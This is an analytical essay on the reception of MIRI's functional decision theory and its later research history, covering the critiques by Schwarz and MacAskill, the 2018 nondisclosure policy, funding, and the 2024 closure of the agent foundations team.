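*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) addresses Newcomb's problem, which philosophers had debated since 1969. You can take a closed box alone or take it along with a second box that visibly holds $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected you to take it alone, and nothing if she expected you to take both. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best effects. Your choice can't change what is already in the closed box, so CDT recommends taking both. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act you would be happiest to learn you had chosen, which is taking the closed box alone.

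Functional decision theory (FDT) also recommends taking only the closed box, but for a different reason. An agent who follows FDT asks which output of its decision procedure would have the best results, given that the predictor has in effect run the same procedure. FDT differs from EDT when a correlation does not come from a prediction. If a lesion caused both a love of smoking and cancer, but smoking itself were harmless, EDT would advise against smoking and FDT would not.

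In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill devised a case in which FDT gives a different answer from both its rivals. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, simulated you to find out which box you would take. She put a bomb in Left only if she predicted you would take Right, and she wrote you a note saying that she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

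Suppose that burning to death is as bad as losing *D* dollars, and that the simulated you saw the bomb and the note too. Under CDT and EDT the bomb is a known fact, so Left costs *D* and Right costs $100. Under FDT you compare the two answers your procedure could give. If it gives Right, you pay $100. If it gives Left, the simulation almost certainly gave Left too, in which case there is no bomb, and the expected cost is *D* × 10⁻²⁴. Under FDT you should therefore take Left, even though you can see the bomb, unless *D* exceeds 10²⁶ dollars.

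| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Take both boxes | Smoke | Right |
| EDT | Take the closed box | Don't smoke | Right |
| FDT | Take the closed box | Smoke | Left |

### Schwarz's referee report

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz described refereeing Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on the theory for a philosophy journal. They had already revised it once. Schwarz advised the editors to accept a resubmission with major revisions, but they rejected the paper, a decision he found understandable. He didn't consider his disagreement with the paper a reason to reject it, since he is rarely convinced by the papers he reads in journals. He thought a paper should make a significant point, be clear, be correctly situated in the literature and support its claims with coherent arguments, and that this one met only the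 first requirement.

Some of his complaints were about scholarship. The paper did not mention similar theories by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier, and it attacked CDT and EDT with familiar examples whose supposed lessons their defenders had long disputed. It also, he thought, misdescribed both theories in places. (The public preprint does list a 1994 work by Gauthier among its forerunners, so that complaint may apply only to the version he refereed.)

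Schwarz's more serious complaints were about definitions. He found that Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes judged an act by what would happen if the agent performed it, and sometimes by what would happen if FDT recommended it. These two standards can give different results. Under FDT, refusing to pay a blackmailer is good because blackmailers tend not to target people who refuse. But an agent who isn't blackmailed has nothing to refuse, so this benefit can't be a result of refusing.

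The second supposition is also hard to make sense of. A decision procedure is a mathematical function, so if it outputs Left, supposing that it outputs Right is like supposing that 2 + 2 = 5. In mathematics, anything follows from such an assumption. If we suppose that FDT recommends taking both of Newcomb's boxes, it follows that the closed box is empty and also that it contains a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares had acknowledged that reasoning from such suppositions was an open problem. Schwarz replied that the details matter, since it was unclear even whether an agent who imagines a different answer to one problem should hold its answers to other problems fixed. He also doubted the paper's claim that FDT could use a theorem of the philosopher James Joyce, because the theorem requires the agent's probabilities to remain consistent under the supposition.

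Schwarz kept all this separate from his view that FDT is wrong. He thinks you would be insane to refuse a single $1 payment to stop someone from revealing a secret that would ruin you. He admitted that this was not much of an objection, because neither side could prove its verdict from neutral premises. Another of his cases is harder to dismiss. You know that having children would make you miserable, but you believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, you would probably not exist, so it advises you to have them and be miserable, even though you already exist. One reader replied that FDT's followers still do better because they are more likely to exist in the first place. Schwarz could see no meaningful statistical sense in which this was true.

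### MacAskill's critique and the replies

MacAskill warned that he was not much of a decision theorist and that his note was sloppier than a philosophy paper. His main objection was that FDT violates a principle he called Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that if you know for certain what each option will bring, you should take the best one. In Bomb, you know that Left means burning to death.

MacAskill also argued that FDT often fails to recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem, the answer that motivated it. A predictor could do better than chance without modelling anyone's reasoning, for example by using nationality, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. Such a predictor is not running your decision procedure, so FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes, just as CDT does. He also doubted that there was any fact about whether two physical processes run the same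 procedure, even when one is a simulation of you. He imagined a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign where ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. The two calculators compute the same thing if the sign's meaning is reversed there, and different things if it isn't.

Demski, who had commented on a draft, gave the most useful reply. He explained that FDT was partly an umbrella term and deliberately vague, but that an older relative, updateless decision theory, had a precise standard of success. It evaluates a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each possible observation, by its expected utility before the agent observes anything. He thought a decision problem should always specify how agents come to be in it. If a trillion trillion agents faced MacAskill's predictor with a policy of taking Left, about one would burn and the others would pay nothing, whereas with a policy of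 taking Right, nearly all of them would pay $100.

MacAskill had anticipated this with an example about sandwiches. If you used to think you preferred avocado but have since learned that you prefer hummus, choosing by your earlier beliefs seems to mean choosing avocado. Demski's answer works here, because the policy with the highest expected utility is to eat whichever you turn out to prefer. Another commenter pointed out that MacAskill had not said what the simulated person saw. If the simulated person saw no bomb, you can infer from seeing one that you are in the rare case where the predictor erred, and updateless decision theory also recommends Right.

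The argument about policies explains why someone might want to *be* an agent that takes Left, but it doesn't show that taking Left is rational once they can see the bomb. MacAskill suggested separating these questions by using CDT to evaluate characters and rules as well as acts, so that it can be right to become a cooperative person even if a particular act of cooperation is a mistake. Schwarz granted that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population. He preferred to ask which theory gives better results across many decision problems, however those problems arose, but conceded that he could not prove his test was better.

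The policy question is the natural one for someone designing an agent, and Bomb is not a serious objection to FDT as an answer to it. But the designer would still need to know when two processes count as running the same procedure, and what to suppose when imagining that the procedure gives a different output, so the complaints about missing definitions apply whatever one thinks of Bomb. Demski's defence was that other theories face similar problems once the agent is a computer program that can prove things about its own actions. Oesterheld and colleagues lend this some support, since they knew of no formal account in the decision theory literature of how to assign the conditional probabilities that EDT needs in problems like Newcomb's.

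### "Cheating Death in Damascus" and the role of social distance

Soares had more success with "Cheating Death in Damascus", the defence of FDT that he and Levinstein published in *The Journal of Philosophy*. In the story behind the title, Death tells a man in Damascus that he will come for him tomorrow. The man can stay or flee to Aleppo, but Death has already predicted his choice and will be waiting in whichever city he chooses. Under CDT, the man has a reason to flee as soon as he expects to stay, and a reason to stay as soon as he expects to flee. Under FDT, he recognizes that Death will meet him either way, so he stays and saves the cost of the journey. Levinstein and Soares acknowledged that a complete version of FDT would need an account of logically impossible suppositions, which Schwarz had criticized it for lacking.

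Schwarz estimates that highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than one submission in twenty, so the referees presumably thought well of the argument, whether or not they believed the theory. MacAskill read a revised version of the paper before writing his critique, and it did not change his mind.

Dewey had offered a different explanation in his 2017 essay, attributing philosophers' lack of interest to social dynamics and poor communication. Although he doubted MIRI's work on agent design, he was "pretty sure" that its decision theory was a very significant step forward for philosophy, and he had expected such work to win more advocates in the profession. He based his view of the decision theory mainly on conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had examined it seriously, and partly on the absence of good objections.

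Schwarz disagreed about the social part, writing that the journal rejected the paper mainly because it lacked clarity and accuracy, not because its authors were outsiders. His account and the later success of a paper with an academic co-author are both compatible with Dewey's point about communication. But Dewey wrote before Schwarz and MacAskill published their objections, and after 2019 it was no longer plausible to say that good objections were lacking.

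Academics have also worked on these problems without adopting FDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer published an argument against CDT in *The Philosophical Quarterly* in 2021. In their later paper with Demski, agents learn to take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, and the three researchers say these agents generally choose as EDT recommends. Discussion of FDT remained lively on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where new essays linking to MacAskill's critique appeared in June and July 2026, including "Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong".

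## Unpublished research and MIRI's own verdict, 2018 to 2026

In November 2018, a year after Open Philanthropy's larger grant, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results private. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, explained the decision and described a research programme that MIRI had begun the year before, alongside agent foundations. The researchers wrote software, much of it in the programming language Haskell, to test their intuitions about how reasoning works. The programme's most ambitious aim was to replace gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, which gradually adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Soares expected powerful systems trained this way to be too opaque to align, and wanted a method that people could understand from the start. He wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

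### Deconfusion and the pre-paradigmatic defence

Soares called the aim of both programmes deconfusion, which he described as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 as much as it confused him at the age of ten. He had wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides (you seem to get 8 = 0).

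In the late nineteenth century, Georg Cantor cleared up this question, which had defeated earlier mathematicians, by saying that two collections have the same size if you can pair off their members. If you add eight new members to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, you can still pair the larger collection with the original one, so 8 plus infinity is infinity. Infinity minus infinity has no single answer because the result depends on which numbers you remove. Removing every number above 8 leaves eight numbers, but removing every even number leaves infinitely many.

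Soares believed that "optimization" and "aiming" an AI at a goal were still confused ideas. He valued logical induction because it gave a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, when a few years earlier nobody could write one down. He was less excited by the particular algorithm and theorems, and he did not expect machine-learning researchers to use them.

If he was right, peer review was a poor way to judge MIRI. Referees ask whether a paper makes progress on a recognized problem by methods that the field trusts. A pre-paradigmatic field has not agreed on either, so referees will tend to prefer problems that someone has already stated precisely, even though stating the problem may be most of the work. Soares complained that AI had no venue for a paper whose message was "we used to be confused about X". He added that the answer usually sounds obvious afterwards,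 much as Yudkowsky had argued in 2016. He apologized for his own academic papers, which he thought explained badly what had confused him. The history of electromagnetism supports his view. Michael Faraday could convey much of what he understood only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes until James Clerk Maxwell turned it into equations, so a reviewer who insisted on equations would have rejected Faraday's work.

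But it is unclear what would count as failure. People can feel less confused about an idea simply because they have got used to it, and we remember Faraday but not the many people whose private intuitions came to nothing. Soares admitted that outsiders would have to judge MIRI's progress mostly by abstract arguments, with little support from demonstrations. In Faraday's case, by contrast, anyone could move a magnet through a coil of wire and detect a current. He also published his work, which is how Maxwell came to read it.

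Soares's account does, however, suggest a test, which is whether other researchers can, after some years, pick up MIRI's concepts and think better with them. He held that deconfusion can pass from one person to another, and that a field grows quickly once this happens. In 2018 he kept meeting people who had read some of MIRI's papers and deeply misunderstood why MIRI had written them. This may only mean that the ideas were unfinished. Outsiders cannot apply the test to ideas that MIRI keeps private.

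### The nondisclosure policy

MIRI called its policy "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. Soares explained that MIRI was in a hurry, that writing for outsiders took time, and that outsiders would get little from half-formed ideas. He also worried that an insight into how to make AI safe might help others make it more powerful.

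Soares illustrated this worry with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so the user knows how large the rounding error can be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and MIRI would want to publish a discovery like that as widely as possible. Probability theory can't recognize a picture of a cat by itself, but it was central to the development of machine learning. Soares could not tell in advance whether MIRI's ideas would turn out to be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. He reported that researchers, including himself, had been shying away from ideas they had not yet checked for danger, and that they thought more freely at retreats where everyone agreed to keep the discussion private.

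Soares expected substantial drawbacks. It would be harder to recruit people, to get criticism from other scientists, to raise money, and to work with outsiders who cared about the same problems.

Soares's concern about dangerous ideas is reasonable, but it could justify withholding almost any deep result, since he thought nobody could predict where such a result would lead. The evidence that secrecy sped up research came from the researchers' own reports. The policy also weakened outside review, which had exposed gaps in one of MIRI's proofs only two years earlier. In the same update, Soares said he had solved the original version of a problem from the agent foundations agenda, about how an agent can trust its successors. He wrote that a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually", but until then outsiders could not check his solution.

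MIRI could have had outsiders review its research without making it public. In 2016 it had presented an early form of logical induction to Christiano and Dewey in confidence, and none of the reasons Soares gave would have prevented it from doing this again.

### What donors could still judge

From 2016, a donor who writes as Larks reviewed each year's AI safety research to help other donors choose between organizations. In *2019 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, Larks (2019) compared the job to GiveWell's work on global health charities and to a securities analyst's work. The basic method was to compare each organization's output with its budget, and it relied heavily on published papers.

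MIRI's research was still public in the period covered by Larks's review for 2017, but Larks found it so abstract, and so rarely applicable to anything current, that it was hard to judge independently. Larks called it a "long-shot bet" on MIRI's view of the strategic situation, but wrote that MIRI was "basically irreplaceable" if that view was correct.

The review for 2018 was the first after MIRI announced its policy. The donor, who had given to MIRI before, now found it hard to do so in good faith when it disclosed so little. Funding people because they say they are doing good work invites abuse. MIRI might have been silent because it had nothing worth publishing, or because its staff enjoyed believing that they had exciting secrets. The researchers were clearly intelligent, but many intelligent people have spent years on pointless work in isolation. Donors could therefore support MIRI's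 private research only if they already trusted the people doing it, though this does not show that the research was bad.

The reviews continued with *2020 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* (Larks, 2020), which covered the second full year of the policy. The reviews for 2020 and 2021 left out infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis one can consider, although MIRI had picked it as one of its two most interesting public projects of 2020. MIRI also warned that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole, so even a donor who read all of it would have seen a skewed sample.

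Open Philanthropy, meanwhile, gave more.

| Grant | Amount | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | Specialist reviews, mostly unfavourable, and wider reasons for support |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | One very positive review of logical induction |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years | Average of a committee's votes |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 over two years | Average of a committee's votes |

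According to MIRI (2020), the last of these was its largest grant to date. Together with the remainder of the 2019 grant, it came to $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of MIRI's predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. (Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) gives a lower figure of $6,243,750, because another $1.46 million was to come through a partnership with the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Ben Delo. Open Philanthropy later dropped the partnership, and other funders supplied the money.)

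Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains how the foundation set the two later figures. Staff and trusted outside advisers read material from several grantees, discussed it, and voted individually on how to divide a fixed budget among the grantees, and the foundation averaged their votes. It had adopted this method because it found it hard to understand each grantee well enough to oversee it properly. It admitted that it was still not vetting these organizations as thoroughly as it would like, and that other donors sometimes overestimated how deep its investigations were.

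Open Philanthropy said in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) that it saw the pros and cons of supporting MIRI much as it had before, and it repeated this in 2020. Neither announcement described a new review of the research, so the larger sums are not evidence that Open Philanthropy thought more highly of MIRI's mathematics.

When MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years (MIRI, 2025), one person asked for a list of its outputs, its budgets, and which projects had succeeded. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, replied that MIRI published no complete list mainly because it wanted to try unusual projects without justifying each one, rather than for secrecy. He accepted that donors who wanted a specific, measurable product should give MIRI less. His reply describes the choice fairly but gives donors little help in deciding whether to give.

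### Would the research help if it succeeded?

A proof can be flawless and still have no bearing on AI safety, so doubts about rigor and doubts about relevance need different answers. Supporters of highly reliable agent design have given four main reasons to think it relevant:

- It might be useful incidentally, by training researchers or producing concepts that others find a use for.
- It might deconfuse the people who later have to align a powerful system.
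- It might lead to a precise specification of a safe agent, which engineers could then build or approximate.
- It might help people predict how advanced AI will behave, and explain why a design goes wrong.

The incidental benefits of MIRI's research are the easiest to establish. For example, logical induction helped inspire a later theory of choice by Oesterheld and colleagues. But almost any serious research has by-products, so they are a weak reason to prefer MIRI's.

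A precise specification would be worth much more, but MIRI's results, including logical induction, were far from one. Soares wrote in 2018 that MIRI did not expect solutions to its research problems to directly show anyone how to build an aligned system.

Prediction is the easiest of the four to test, and Dewey had found no example of it in 2017. A useful theory that predicts how real systems will behave may also be impossible. A few equations describe the motion of the planets very well, but no short theory describes an economy in comparable detail. If a trained network reasons using thousands of special-purpose tricks, a theory of the ideal reasoner may roughly describe their combined effect without predicting when they will fail. Soares noted that most people at MIRI did not expect a solution to alignment to be nearly as compact as Maxwell's equations.

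The case then rests mostly on deconfusion. Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, told Soares that without this concept MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane". Some alignment researchers outside MIRI's leadership go further and consider the broad goals of agent foundations essential to any serious approach. They may be right that someone needs to understand what an agent is before building a very powerful one. The 2016 advisers' doubts were mostly about whether the problems MIRI chose, such as how to assign probabilities to the digits of pi, would lead to that understanding, and more careful proofs would not have resolved those doubts.

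### What MIRI gave up in 2020

MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quoted Soares as saying that the new research had "largely failed", two years after he had seen no sign of it dying. He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He was referring to the private research begun in 2017, above all the search for an alternative to gradient descent. This did not include agent foundations, and a MIRI employee had to correct some readers who thought it did.

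MIRI's stated reasons were that it had made less progress than it hoped and that its leaders thought the work was moving too slowly, given how soon very capable AI might arrive. Soares did not know whether to blame how MIRI had carried out the research, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. Some researchers left, while others stayed to try to rescue the project or look for something new.

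MIRI deserves credit for admitting this publicly while it still depended on donors. The admission also partly answers the question of what would count as failure, since its leaders evidently had some standard and applied it, though nobody else could. Other researchers can learn from a failed approach if they know what someone tried and where it broke down, but they can't learn either from an announcement that the leaders had lost hope. In the 2025 discussion, Sabien gave his personal view of a research push that he dated to 2020 and 2021. He called it "absolutely the right bet", but said that it had resulted in "(essentially) nothing".

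Agent foundations research produced more public work during the same period. Garrabrant developed Cartesian frames, a way to describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel created infra-Bayesianism and also published a paper in the *Journal of Applied Logics* on estimating the answers to hard computational problems. The paper apparently grew out of "Optimal Predictors", the unpublished draft that had divided Open Philanthropy's reviewers in 2016.

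### The end of MIRI's agent foundations team

In January 2024 MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that the alignment field, explicitly including MIRI's own work, was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. He again cited poor results and lack of time. Researchers had made little progress compared with what was needed, and the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more impressive than some people at MIRI expected. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast was that human-level general AI was nine years away. But politicians and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted.

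Bourgon's colleague Lisa Thiergart dissented in a footnote. She thought research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that stronger technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, would persuade regulators and AI companies more than philosophical arguments would.

A reader objected that MIRI was giving up on foundational research too soon. The reader estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried to develop original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Physicists had similarly spent decades looking for the ether, the medium in which they thought light travelled, before Einstein showed that they didn't need it. The objection is a good reason not to infer from MIRI's disappointment that the whole enterprise is hopeless. But it supports trying a wider range of approaches more than continuing with MIRI's.

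That June, MIRI (2024) announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month. Abram Demski, who lost his job, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. MIRI called the team's work "stellar" but explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that this kind of research would produce significant results in time.

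Time may not have been the only reason. MIRI wanted governments to halt the development of more powerful AI, and one commenter asked why it would not keep funding the research that a halt would allow time for. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that it still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations "in particular". He himself thought it was good that the research existed. MIRI's leaders had apparently come to rank agent foundations below other alignment work as well as below policy, but they did not say that its theorems were wrong or its methods careless.

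By December 2025, MIRI had a communications team of about seven people and a technical governance team that studied how to halt the race to superintelligence, for example by monitoring computer chips (MIRI, 2025). It still supported "a small amount" of its own alignment research. Its median budget for 2026 was $8 million, including $2.3 million for research, which was now largely governance work. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, so money was no longer a pressing concern. Both gifts came after the change of strategy, so they are weak evidence of what the donors thought of the earlier mathematics.

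In its current account of its history, MIRI writes that its "efforts failed to prevent the current emergency" and that nobody is on track to solve alignment before companies build AI smarter than people. MIRI is judging its whole mission here, including decades of outreach as well as research.

Jeremy Gillen announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that Garrabrant, Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni would join him at an organization called Resolution to continue research in the spirit of MIRI's former agent foundations team. This line of work has been peer reviewed only occasionally since 2018. Demski's paper with Oesterheld and Conitzer went through peer review in 2023, but Garrabrant presented Cartesian frames as a series of online posts.
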